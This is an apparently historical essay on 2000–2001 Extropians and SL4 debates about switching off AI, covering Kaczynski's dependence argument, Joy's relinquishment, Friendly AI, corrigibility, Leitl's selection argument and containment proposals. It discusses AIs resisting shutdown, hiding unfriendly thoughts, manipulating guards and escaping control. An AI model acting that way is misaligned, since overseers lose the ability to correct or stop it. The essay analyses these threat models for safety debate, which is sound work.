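Most of the lists' arguments about switching off an AI involved a contest in which the machine outwits its keeper or moves too fast for anyone to follow. The argument that people would come to depend on the machines requires no such contest. Joy (2000) quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired* magazine, where he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might wipe out the human race. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so readers could hardly attribute his worries to ignorance of computers.

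The argument came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. In 1995 Kaczynski sent two newspapers a manifesto signed "FC" and threatened to send another bomb unless one of them printed it. The *Washington Post* published FC's *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) that September, on the advice of the Attorney General and the director of the FBI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then quoted the passage in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers learn who wrote it only when they turn the page. Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of the book in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning, and he began handing friends the book to watch them discover who had written the passage.

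### How the argument works

Kaczynski asks the reader to suppose that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people do. Either people then let the machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control. In the case where the machines decide, he doesn't expect anyone to hand over power deliberately, nor does he expect the machines to seize it. He expects people to drift:

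1. Machines' decisions bring better results than human ones, so people let machines make more of them.
2. Society and its problems grow more complex while the machines grow more intelligent, so people go on delegating.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control.
4. People can't just switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

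This can happen even if the machine isn't hostile and doesn't care whether it stays on. Wiener's operator reached the switch too late because he didn't know what the machine was doing. Kaczynski's operators may know exactly what it is doing and have plenty of time to switch it off, but they leave it running because everything that depends on it would stop too.

The last step, that shutting the machines down would be suicidal, is the weakest. It holds only if neither people nor other machines can replace them. A city depends on electricity, but its engineers can usually shut down a faulty power station without blacking out the city, because other stations take up the load. Kaczynski argues that people couldn't replace the machines because the decisions have become too complex. He doesn't consider other machines, because he writes about "the machines" as though they formed one system. He also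 doesn't explain why people couldn't gradually reduce their dependence over several decades. Rivalry of the kind Cade described would be one reason, since whoever withdrew first would fall behind.

Kaczynski says only that nobody can guess how the machines would behave. He doesn't try to show that they would decide badly. If they decided well, people would be powerless but might be comfortable.

Keeping humans in charge doesn't help much in his account, because a tiny elite would control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everybody else, and a humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after people's needs, find them wholesome hobbies and treat the dissatisfied, leaving everyone else with the status of domestic animals. The elite could still switch the machines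 off, but the people with the most reason to want this would have no way to do it.

Joy took the passage as an illustration of unintended consequences and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics, which had bred resistant bacteria. He soon moved on to other dangers, quoting Moravec, who expected superior robots to squeeze people out much as North American mammals had displaced South America's marsupials. When Joy took these worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with robots, but as a reply to Kaczynski this would concede the point, since people would drift into dependence on the machines through gradual changes they got used to.

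Joy's main concern was self-replication. He told the *Washington Post* that something able to copy itself would be as hard to recall as mosquitoes are to eradicate. This is also an argument about switching technology off, but it is almost the reverse of Kaczynski's, which was that people would be able to stop the machines that fed them but wouldn't dare. Joy feared a self-copying plague that nobody could stop, even though everyone would want to. His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Most of his critics on the lists attacked this remedy.

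### The first replies

Smith (2000) brought Joy's article to the Extropians list on 13 March in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*. Smith, who read the list only through its archive, called the article thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian". Smith's summary covered grey goo, engineered plagues and the comparison with nuclear weapons, but left out the passage about people depending on machines. Smith predicted that an overwhelming majority of people would agree with Joy that humanity's end should be prevented.

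Three hours later, a reply came from a subscriber whose name the archive has lost and who writes rather like Finney. The writer hadn't yet read the article but distinguished two meanings of the end of humanity. One was the end of people biologically and mentally like those of the past. The other was the end of all minds with any resemblance to ours, as in a world of mindless grey goo. Extropians would oppose the loss of all such minds, but many accepted that humanity might become entirely nonbiological. Some, like Moravec, didn't mind if no present-day human survived, because they regarded intelligent machines as our children. The writer thought resisting such children sounded like "mindless genetic programming" and needed a better justification.

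This was a common attitude on the list. Later that year, *The Extropian Creed* by Goertzel described working toward the obsolescence of the human race through AI and robots as one part of extropianism. Anyone who held this view had less reason to want an off switch. But the distinction doesn't fit Kaczynski's scenario very well. The people in it are alive and biologically unchanged, but they have lost the ability to run their own affairs. And the machines that run things for them could make excellent decisions about power and food without being minds that anyone would want as heirs.

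The list soon began discussing Kaczynski himself instead of examining the passage on its merits. Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, called the article "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and thought it a little sad to find such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. Hanson found it curious that people were shocked to agree with Kaczynski about something, and asked whether they would be shocked if he had written that the sun would rise tomorrow. Fabulich answered that Kaczynski's crimes stemmed partly from the beliefs he shared with Joy. In April, Chris Hibbert argued that the only reason to mention Kaczynski was to use him as an icon of hostility to technology. Finney wrote that Kaczynski was "a piker" next to Joy, because Joy's remedy would kill far more people than a few mail bombs had.

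### The "spiritual robots" symposium

On 1 April several subscribers went to Stanford University to hear Joy speak. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised a symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The panel included Kurzweil, Moravec, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the writer Kevin Kelly, whose answer appears in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, the speakers disagreed mainly about how soon intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous self-replicating ones would be.

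In a long report to the list, Mike Linksvayer wrote that Joy's case rested on engineered pathogens. Joy argued that if millions of people could make a plague in the basement, a few of them would, and everyone would die. He put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent, as Linksvayer remembered it, and gave few details of relinquishment beyond mentioning arms-control treaties and strict liability for corporations. The report doesn't mention dependence on machines.

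Merkle's reply was the "broadcast architecture", in which nanomachines receive instructions from outside instead of carrying a full set of their own. In principle, stopping the broadcast stops the machines. Linksvayer objected that the design might not save money, since he expected built-in instructions to be cheap, and that someone could exploit a security bug to broadcast bad instructions. He thought it would be simpler and safer to build machines that did one task a set number of times and then died. These are good questions about whether the switch would work, but even a perfect switch would not solve Kaczynski's problem if people had come to depend on what the nanomachines made.

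Kelly's answer to the symposium's question was "NO WAY". He expected machine intelligences to fill many specialised niches, as a calculator does, with none of them replacing people completely. He may be right about replacement, but people would still depend on specialised machines if they needed all of them and had forgotten how to do the work themselves.

Spike Jones, another subscriber in the audience, kept his opinion of "neo-ludditism" but thought Joy had made strong arguments that somebody needed to address. He added that his own company had shown how philosophical arguments "go out the window when there is money to be made". This is also a fair account of why an owner might leave a profitable machine running, though Jones didn't connect it with off switches.

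### The case against relinquishment

Finney posted the fullest critique on the list on 14 March. He complained that Joy had counted the dangers of technology but ignored the harm of giving it up. Finney argued that relinquishment would require universal monitoring, and that halting economic growth would mean suffering and death for poor people around the world. He also thought Joy had considered how bad the dangers could be but not how likely they were. He admitted making the same mistake about the Y2K bug, a computer date fault that many people had expected to cause chaos that January but that turned out to be a non-event. Pruitt (2000), in *The future doesn't need us*, worried that the article would become a "marketing slick" for people who wanted more state control.

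Not everyone was hostile. A subscriber called Zero Powers was as keen on advanced technology as anyone there, but understood Kurzweil to give humanity a 50 per cent chance of avoiding extinction and wanted more convincing before voting to take that risk. Robert Bradbury put the chance at 80 to 90 per cent and replied that waiting was also dangerous, since he believed hunger alone killed as many people as a full jumbo jet crashing every hour. He worried most about self-evolving AI with no moral code.

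More gave the official reply in May, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment couldn't work because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with massive benefits and military uses. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible people gave the technologies up, the irresponsible would be left with the most powerful tools. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on defences, including ways of limiting a runaway superintelligence. He also considered relinquishment unethical because it would delay cures for disease and ageing. He wrote that mere survival was not enough for him, even if relinquishment made it more likely. On 18 May the institute sent the media and the list a press release that repeated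 the ethical objection and said that holding back would shift power into dangerous hands.

Finney and More both wrote that Joy offered only Moravec as support for his claims about the danger from intelligent machines. Kaczynski's passage is longer than the Moravec quotation and comes shortly before it in Joy's article, so presumably they had read it and did not count it as an argument about AI. More, who accused Joy of not doing his reading, also wrote that the conversation that started Joy worrying was between Kurzweil and Moravec, when Joy had said it was between Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle.

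Wired's readers were kinder to Joy than the list had been. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message posted to the list in June, describes about ten pages of letters from 85 people in the magazine's July issue. The writer had expected them to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here" and was disappointed that most were favourable. Kurzweil's letter accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular dangerous applications but warned that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground. Vinge liked the granularity and added that a relinquishment was probably bad if enforcing it required technology that had not been relinquished. In October, Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) again argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight.

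The objections to a global ban are strong, but they also make the dependence argument more plausible. If the benefits are too great for people to give up machines they don't yet have, people are even less likely to switch off machines that already feed them. And if slowing growth would kill the poor, as Finney feared, shutting down a fully automated economy would presumably kill far more people. In February 2001, Yudkowsky came close to accepting the dependence claim while rejecting Joy's remedy. He wrote that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and that only the remedies were unworkable, but he was defending Joy's list of threats in general and didn't single out dependence.

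### Replies that bear on dependence

Some of the replies make points that could answer Kaczynski, though their writers seldom aimed them at him. Finney's main economic point was comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a robot can write a hundred pages or cook ten meals in an hour, while a person can write one page or cook one meal. To cook a meal, the robot gives up ten pages of writing and the person gives up only one, so both can gain if the person cooks, the robot writes, and they trade.

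Finney used this argument against Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. It only partly answers Moravec, because a person's share of the gain may be too small to live on. And it supports Kaczynski's case, because the person who gives up writing to cook is better off while the robot keeps working, but has more to lose if somebody switches it off.

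Bradbury's faith in engineering has a similar drawback. He argued that people were learning from research on secure transactions and reliable networks how to build systems that do little harm when they break, and cited an aeroplane that had recently landed in San Francisco with one wheel up. Better engineering would make it less likely that anyone needed to switch the machines off, but it would also give people a good reason to rely on them more.

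Human enhancement is a more serious answer because it challenges Kaczynski's third step. If people improved their minds as fast as the machines improved, the decisions might never become too complex for them. More proposed that humanity should "embrace and extend" machine intelligence, connecting it to human bodies and organisations until the machines "become part of us". Clements also thought people would have to modify themselves, and he agreed with Hillis that they would get used to the changes. He expected the article to be a watershed. He wrote that nobody was in control of technology and that humanity was past the point of no return, because it was using up its stored resources and already needed technical substitutes.

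Clements thus accepted most of what Kaczynski said about drift but wasn't alarmed by it. Enhancement might well let people understand the system they lived in if human minds could keep up, though nobody on the list showed that they could. It wouldn't restore people's ability to turn the machines off. Someone who thinks partly with a machine can't turn it off without losing part of their own mind, so the merger that More recommended would make a shutdown even more like suicide.

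Hanson also compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather, horrified that his descendants might "incrementally and voluntarily" choose to become more robotic. He argued that people can be happy and productive in a much wider range of conditions than such a grandfather supposes. This is a reasonable defence of a future that people have chosen, but Hanson didn't discuss Kaczynski's worry that a series of voluntary choices, each sensible, could take away the option of choosing differently later.

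On SL4, a subscriber forwarded the *Washington Post*'s report on Joy. Greg A, the head of Fact Technologies, replied that people should extend their control of the universe through "successive legions" of automation, while restraining its growth enough to keep their essential humanity. His example was a telephone service that he rated as competent as a high-school intern. He proposed delegating more to automation but did not say who would restrain its growth.

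A better reply to the step about complexity came almost by accident in April, when a subscriber using the name T0Morrow mocked Joy for having told the online magazine *Salon* that people had designed the whole economic system. T0Morrow wrote that economies result from human action but not from human design. Applied to Kaczynski's argument, this means that people already live inside a system too complex for anyone to run, and that most of them do well out of it, so losing the ability to make all the decisions needn't be a disaster. But nobody can switch off the economy, just as Kaczynski predicted that nobody would be able to switch off the machines. There is also less reason to trust the machines, because a market responds to what people will pay for, and a system that no longer needs human work might not.

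One subscriber did treat dependence as something to prevent. The idea had an odd precedent in August 1998, when someone on the list suggested weakening a malevolent superintelligence by sabotaging computers, so that people would learn to rely on them less. Avatar Polymorph (1998), in *5,000,000 transhumans*, answered that such a mind would soon build its own technology and could turn people's weapons against them. That objection is fair if the machine is hostile, but it doesn't apply to Kaczynski's case.

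Yudkowsky gave the more practical version. In July 2000, subscribers were discussing whether the government could use Carnivore, the FBI's system for monitoring internet traffic, to shut down the internet. Yudkowsky replied on 16 July that somebody should have built an emergency shutdown system long ago, for sophisticated viruses or a malicious AI less intelligent than a human. He thought it would be a bad idea to let society reach the point where a shutdown could cause havoc on the scale people had feared from Y2K. He argued that as long as everyone knew a "Big Red Switch" existed, they would be a little more reluctant to build elevators and power plants that needed the internet.

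Yudkowsky didn't mention Joy or Kaczynski, but his is the most direct answer to the dependence argument among these replies. Kaczynski assumed that people would go on delegating until the switch was useless, and Yudkowsky proposed using the switch to discourage them from delegating. But the switch discourages people only while they expect somebody to use it. Yudkowsky said that industry would "scream their heads off" at a needless shutdown, and that the system would probably stay unused outside a genuine emergency. A company deciding whether to connect its power plant could therefore bet that the shutdown would never come, and every company that made the bet would make a shutdown more damaging for everyone else. Regular drills might have kept the threat believable, but he didn't suggest any.

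## 2000 and 2001: from off switches to motives

Yudkowsky didn't expect his Big Red Switch to stop a superintelligence. By September 2000 he was a research fellow at the new Singularity Institute, which intended to build a superintelligence. If nobody could restrain such a machine, people's safety would depend on its motives.

Zero Powers raised the problem on the Extropians list on 5 September, in a thread that had begun as congratulations to Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, a director of the institute. Zero Powers understood why people would want a friendly AI, but asked "why would the AI want to be friendly to us?" Zero Powers imagined being the AI and feeling exploited by lesser minds that kept bringing it their "puny, little problems" when it could be out exploring. The worry wasn't about malice like that of the Blight, the hostile superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

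Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers, as an evolved human, would feel this way. Evolution gave people a bias towards themselves and a sharp sense of when others are exploiting them, because both helped their ancestors. The AI would not have evolved, so it needn't have either trait. This argument removes a reason to expect resentment without showing why the AI would help. Yudkowsky suggested that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". That doesn't follow, because ignoring people would then be no worse than obeying them.

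He gave a better answer two days later. Jon Reeves had asked why an AI would want to be *un*friendly, since exterminating or enslaving billions of people would take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no such motive. But he warned that it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and "use us for spare parts". Reeves also thought that, like most intelligent beings, it might value diversity. Yudkowsky asked how that goal would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". He said an AI would have the goal of being friendly to humans "Because the programming team put it there." Clemmensen had already argued in 1996 that an AI might wipe out humanity incidentally, and Yudkowsky now concluded that somebody would have to design it to be friendly.

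Zero Powers doubted that a curious mind would spend its time granting wishes, or that anyone could build a superintelligence without curiosity. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could seek knowledge in order to grant wishes better. He called friendliness the supergoal, which the AI would pursue for its own sake, and curiosity a subgoal, which it would pursue only as a means. In October, Zero Powers pointed out that an AI that is better at manipulating reality can also be unfriendly more efficiently. Yudkowsky's scheme therefore depended entirely on the supergoal staying in place.

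It was not clear that it would. When Zero Powers asked what would happen once the AI began to ask existential questions, Yudkowsky replied that if there was no objective morality, the questions had no answers and so would do no harm. If there was an objective morality, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway". Zero Powers took this as conceding that there would be little assurance of a human-friendly AI. That seems right, because although Yudkowsky no longer relied on objective morality to make an AI good, he still allowed it to overrule whatever the programmers had put in.

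### Getting it right the first time

Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, thought people could limit what a superintelligence was able to do in the physical world, just as no sensible person would put a toddler in charge of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that people had no choice. He argued that the machine could act on the world as soon as one bit of information left its computer, even as text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory, because it could manipulate the guards too. He had used much the same argument against Crocker and Finlayson, but he now concluded that the designers had to get the AI right the first time, by building one that, "because it is one's friend", would recover from their mistakes.

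Zero Powers asked who had ever got anything right the first time. Yudkowsky admitted that making no errors was an improbable goal, although he had once written a large C++ module that compiled and ran without problems. He wanted to avoid *nonrecoverable* errors. He argued that the programmers could correct the AI while it was stupid, and that it could recognise errors itself once it was smart.

This leaves a gap between the two stages, because an AI might learn to evade its programmers before it learned to find its own mistakes. Intelligence also helps with only some kinds of error. An AI that wanted the wrong thing could check its work very carefully and find nothing to fix. Yudkowsky did have a reply about mistakes an AI might make when changing itself. He wrote that if it wasn't smart enough to avoid them, it should be smart enough to know this, and would help people add safeguards.

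Zero Powers called this "a very thin line of 'what-ifs'" and doubted that anyone could teach an AI about friendship without also teaching it about enmity. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't counting on the AI to return anyone's friendship. He said it would trust its programmers only if that was the correct decision, so they had to deserve its trust. He considered it "an engineering necessity" not to treat the AI as an adversary, because friendly programmers would want to tell it the truth and help it understand. He thought the AI would diverge from programmers who were at odds with it.

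Programmers have a practical reason to be honest with an AI. If they correct it by telling it things, they lose that means of correction once it has reason to think they lie. They can still keep an off switch, provided they tell the AI about it.

### Leitl's case: selection removes friendliness

Eugene Leitl (2000) doubted that good design would be enough to keep an AI friendly. As he understood Yudkowsky's plan, the starting conditions would be set up so carefully that the first AI to take off would stay friendly, occupy the whole niche and keep everyone else from following, "effectively becoming a pet god". Leitl warned that if an AI keeps rewriting parts of itself, "Darwin really really wants to come in through every back door".

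Leitl built up the case over about a month. In September he had argued from game theory that agents cooperate if they meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and both profit. He thought a superintelligence would not meet the third condition, because it would gain no more from people than people gain from an ant colony three streets away. He also did not expect intelligence to produce kindness, since humans are intelligent and, in his words, the "biggest predators" on the planet.

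The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. The first AI loose on the network sends out mutated copies of itself, much as a computer worm does.
2. Copying is far faster than adding computers, even with nanotechnology, so the copies run short of computers at once. Leitl called this "instant resource scarcity".
3. The copies differ, and those that are better at getting and keeping computers leave more descendants.
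4. Helping people uses resources that could have gone into copying, so the helpful lines dwindle.

Leitl left the fourth step mostly implicit. A small reproductive disadvantage would be enough to make friendly copies rare. Suppose that friendly and indifferent copies start in equal numbers, and that friendly ones leave one per cent fewer descendants in each generation. After 1,000 generations, the ratio of friendly to indifferent copies is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one to 23,000. At a generation a minute, that takes less than seventeen hours. These figures are only an illustration, and the result does not hold if friendliness brings no disadvantage or if the friendly copies can act together to suppress the others.

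Yudkowsky asked what goal would make an AI want to branch into many different lines. He argued that doing so wouldn't help it be friendly, survive or be happy. He thought it was plausible only if the AI had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense. Leitl replied that no goal was needed, because imperfect copying and limited resources were enough.

Leitl was right that selection can happen without anyone wanting it. But it requires variation that descendants inherit, and software can check a copy bit for bit against the original. An AI that wanted its copies to share its goals could at least start them off identical. Leitl replied that an AI that wanted influence beyond one place would have to set up a population of remote clones and keep them "brittle" so that they never turned malign. He called these "complex assumptions". Brittleness is especially difficult for a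 seed AI, which works by changing itself, because preserving its goals while rewriting almost everything else is much harder than copying a file.

J. R. Molloy, Leitl's main opponent in the thread, wanted to make AIs friendly through selection, by letting millions of them compete, breeding from the friendliest and terminating the rest. Leitl asked how anyone could supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would turn hostile in any situation. When Molloy remarked that dog bites are almost never fatal, Leitl asked readers to imagine a world in which a single bite kills everybody. He also argued that the AIs would not all take off in the same minute, so only the first to start improving itself explosively would matter, and Molloy still had to explain why that one would remain friendly. This argument is a good reply to breeding for docility, and it also bears on Hanson's hope that AIs would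 police each other. But it doesn't help Leitl's own case, because an AI that far ahead might have no competitors, and without competitors there is little selection.

Leitl thought that trying to switch rogue AIs off would make matters worse. In a message that Samantha Atkins quoted on 28 September, he listed people's attempts to shut them down as one of the pressures that would drive them to evolve. He thought the AIs would probably kill everyone "just to be on the safe side", and said he would do the same in their place. Atkins asked why they would bother. Once the AIs could reprogram themselves, she wrote, they would soon reach the point where people couldn't kill them without killing themselves too. She meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski's argument ends with the same point.

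Leitl acknowledged that he had no method of keeping AIs friendly. He wanted people to avoid AIs based on evolutionary algorithms until uploading was mature, so that humans could speed themselves up first. On 7 September he had written that he was "sleeping quite safely" about Yudkowsky's project as long as it didn't copy biology or use evolutionary algorithms. His lack of worry reflected his doubt that the project would work. The day before, he had said there was every reason to think explicit programming would never produce a superintelligence, and had illustrated this with the error message a computer gives when somebody types "make SI".

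By the end of the month Leitl wanted the law to keep research on self-mutating code permanently offline. This was one of several containment proposals on the list that autumn. He added that if somebody was about to build a superhuman AI too early, in defiance of a universal moratorium, he would "nuke him without a second thought". Another subscriber asked how that would work against 20,000 students in their dormitories. Leitl clarified that he would bomb individual facilities, but admitted he didn't like where the logic was leading and wrote that there "must be a more constructive way out".

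### Jones asks for an off switch

In early November Brian Atkins joked that the Singularity Institute's official car was a heavy BMW, in case its staff needed a quick getaway. Spike Jones, who had been in the audience for Joy's talk at Stanford, asked where they planned to run to if they succeeded. He then made the "semi-serious point" that whenever Drexler or Merkle spoke in public about nanotechnology, they mentioned safeguards, such as Merkle's broadcast architecture for stopping the machines remotely. Jones asked what the institute's equivalent was, and whether any technology would let it "hit the off switch if something goes awry".

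Brian Atkins answered on 6 November that safety was constantly in the back of his mind, and that the institute would work on it during the project. He said everything was still conceptual and an off switch was "not currently in the plans", though it might become more feasible later. The institute mainly intended to reduce all possible risks before hitting the "on switch". He compared this with the Foresight Institute's aim of reducing the risks of nanotechnology before the public got hold of it, but he thought his own institute was better placed because it had "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could run simulations of how things might develop.

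The answer was candid, but its reasons are weak. Controlling the starting conditions helps only if someone can work out what they lead to. A simulation could show how a simplified model behaves, but to show what a seed AI would do, it would have to run the seed AI or something very close to it. Atkins also mentioned a rival project, due for completion by 2003, that he thought had a real chance of "waking up". That gave the institute a reason to hurry, and it is hard to hurry while also removing every risk beforehand.

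Samantha Atkins told Jones that she knew of no way to be really safe around a superintelligence. She asked if he would start it up in space, with plenty of weapons trained on it, and recalled a science-fiction story in which that hadn't gone well.

Yudkowsky replied to Jones separately. He admitted that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed objective morality by default. He said he had got over this and was writing a paper on the subject that put everything in terms of cause and effect. He didn't mention the switch. Jones was satisfied, compared AI with research on nuclear fission in the 1930s, and told them all to carry on. More (2000) announced in *AI safeguards* that the Extropy Institute's retreat the following year would cover whether such safeguards were feasible.

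Jones had also thanked Brian Atkins but asked him for some kind of escape mechanism, "more convincing than Clarke's automatic cable cutter" on the power cord of HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001* stories. Adrian Tymes asked what there would be to escape from. Ten years earlier few people had used the internet, he wrote, and now nobody could destroy it for long, because the people who relied on it would repair it. If AIs improved people's lives as much, people would adopt them as quickly, and the only lasting escape would be to go forward until nobody needed to escape. Tymes was restating the dependence argument as good news. His comparison shows how hard it is to switch off something millions want to keep running, but not that they would be right to keep it.

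### *Creating Friendly AI*

The institute launched the promised paper, by then nearly as long as a book, on 15 June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) begins with stories that cast AIs as enemies to enslave, allies who might betray people or comrades whose affection might not last. Yudkowsky traces these stories to human social instincts. In the rest of the paper, he treats friendliness as a matter of design and rules out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He writes that such solutions might work very well in the short term but would "fail utterly" in the long term.

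He deals with the off switch in a discussion of what counts as a cautious assumption. Somebody forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume that half as many drivers will come as expected. The engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. In the same way, a cautious forecaster might expect AI to develop slowly and remain weak, but its designer should plan for the opposite. Yudkowsky sets out the contrasts in two tables, from which these are the ones most relevant to shutdown and correction:

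| | What a designer might hope | What Yudkowsky tells designers to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Power | The AI needs human cooperation to survive | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Shutdown | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version must have no nonrecoverable errors |
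| Inspection | People can observe its thinking and know it is Friendly | It could probably hide unfriendly thoughts |
| Programmers | They have completely understood the problem | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

This is a good argument against relying on an off switch, but a designer who expects the switch to fail can still install it in case the AI turns out to be slower or weaker than feared. Former list members still argue over this. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, some favour several layers of imperfect safeguards over what they see as Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety.

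### How the AI would come to want correction

Yudkowsky divides the work into three problems. "Content" is getting a particular decision right, "acquisition" is building an AI that can learn what is friendly, and "structure" is building one that *wants* to learn it. He considers only structure unique to Friendly AI, since any capable AI must be able to learn. He expects programmers to get some of the content wrong, but an AI with the right structure would look for these mistakes itself and welcome help in fixing them. Later researchers called an AI's acceptance of correction "corrigibility".

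He illustrates this with an imaginary planet where people fight politically over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right and the Sinisters want the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents because they value human life. Suppose Dexter programmers build an AI to direct traffic and tell it to send cars to the right.

If keeping cars on the right is the AI's supergoal, accident figures give it no reason to switch sides, and a programmer who tries to switch it to the left is interfering with its only goal. If the AI has learned the rule together with the reason for it, the rule is a belief about how to prevent accidents, and the AI changes sides when the figures show that the left is safer. It also has a reason to have programmers check its work, because a mistake it hasn't noticed is causing deaths.

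The same approach has to work for higher-level goals. An AI whose only goal was to minimise accidents might forbid driving. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to be sensitive to what its programmers intended, and to learn how they make moral judgements as well as which judgements they have made. It could then treat "fewest accidents" as another imperfect statement of what they wanted, and ask them about difficult cases.

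Yudkowsky assumes that the AI understands its own goal system and can rewrite it, so a correction that programmers force on it may disappear the next time it improves itself. For the correction to last, the AI has to agree with it and make it part of what it believes about its own goals. This is a better reason for avoiding an adversarial attitude than any he had given on the list.

The AI needs some standard for deciding what counts as a mistake and whose corrections to accept. If that standard is wrong, the AI may reject the corrections it needs most. Yudkowsky partly admits this. He writes that even an informal teacher acting on gut instinct might succeed with a well-structured AI, but that there are "several obvious ways" for the process to go wrong unless the AI starts with strong ideas about what to absorb.

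He is less careful about a sceptic's example, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. He replies that everyone in the audience knows this is unfriendly, and that the AI's designers might not need to compromise if it fully understood the complexity behind that judgement. But Bostrom had pointed out in 1998 that knowing what is good is separate from wanting it. An AI might understand the audience's judgement perfectly and still carry on with the proof.

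Jones had asked what the institute would do if something went awry. Yudkowsky's design answers this for mistakes in content, which the AI would help to find and fix. A mistake in structure could make the AI refuse help, so the design relies mainly on avoiding such mistakes. This changes Jones's question to how to build an AI that never needs an off switch.

### Leitl's objection after 2001

Yudkowsky conceded part of Leitl's case. In *Creating Friendly AI* he writes that developing AIs as an evolving population would make friendliness substantially harder to achieve, and that designers should assume one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. He also wants friendliness to be robust enough to survive radiation flipping bits in memory and any number of programming errors. These precautions would reduce the variation that selection depends on, but they don't address what happens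 when a friendly AI competes with others that devote all their resources to growth.

He answered that problem mainly by expecting a single AI to take off first and gain almost absolute physical power. In one possible outcome, the "Sysop Scenario", a Friendly superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space and makes it physically impossible to harm people without their consent. A successful Sysop could keep dangerous competitors from arising, so Leitl's selection would have little to act on. But nobody could switch the Sysop off if it turned out to be wrong. Leitl told Yudkowsky in June 2002 that "absolute control and absolute enforcement" were intrinsically evil, whatever the nature of the deity. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too, and complained that people kept confusing the Sysop Scenario with the basic principles of Friendly AI. He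 was right that an AI can be friendly without running the world, but his answer to the selection argument is much weaker without an AI that can control its competitors.

Leitl also kept asking for more time. In April 2001 he wrote that he didn't care what AIs wanted if they were big, fast, growing exponentially and subject to evolution, and asked people to "hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky answered the point about evolution with three links to his draft and spent the rest of his message on delay. He compared two policies. The first has a 1 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 99 per cent chance of leading to a 60 per cent risk of extinction, or 59.4 per cent overall. The second has a fixed 20 per cent risk, which is clearly better. The arithmetic is correct, but he chose the numbers himself, and they hold only if trying to slow down would nearly always make things worse.

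In the 2002 exchange, he justified that assumption by saying that delay would hold back universities before companies, companies before the military, and democracies before rogue states. Michael Roy Ames (2002) added that people could run such experiments on millions of computers around the world, so nobody could stop them all. Neither argument is about whether the institute itself should wait. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, describes one pressure against waiting: people who want to build general AI lose a great deal of status if they say "I'm not ready to write code".

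Leitl told Yudkowsky in that exchange that his only instructions to a seed AI about to take off would be "emergency shutdown and/or liberal application of high explosive", followed by a report to the "Turing police". Yudkowsky asked how he would justify them to an AI, or to another human. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind can catch its makers' mistakes "if the mind can see the mistake as a mistake", but Leitl wanted the shutdown for cases where the AI couldn't see the mistake.

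## 2000 and 2001: proposals to keep an AI in a box

By the start of October 2000, Leitl had attacked so many plans that Yudkowsky said he was getting confused. As far as Yudkowsky could tell, Leitl expected seed AI, nanotechnology and uploading all to end in disaster. In a thread on the Extropians list titled "Let's hear Eugene's ideas", Leitl was challenged to say what he would do instead. On 2 October another subscriber, James Rogers, explained what he thought Leitl's main worry was and offered his own containment plan.

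Rogers thought researchers cared about developing an AI but gave hardly any thought to deploying it. He called their deployment schemes "extremely half-assed", to the point of gross negligence. He wanted people to run the deployment like a military operation, with a vast number of contingency plans. If the plans weren't ready by the time somebody built an AI, he thought its owners should put "hard resource constraints" on it until they were.

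### Rogers's limits on hardware

Rogers wanted to limit the resources an AI could use to think, whereas Crocker's 1996 proposal restricted what it could do to the outside world. Rogers didn't list the resources, but processors and memory are the obvious ones. He had seen no convincing argument that people couldn't control an AI's growth, and he reasoned that it would have to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else.

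This matters because the arguments about persuasion had assumed an AI much smarter than the person guarding it. In December 1999, Yudkowsky expected to lose to an AI with sixteen times a human's processing power. An AI with only a human's processing power might be no more persuasive than a good salesman.
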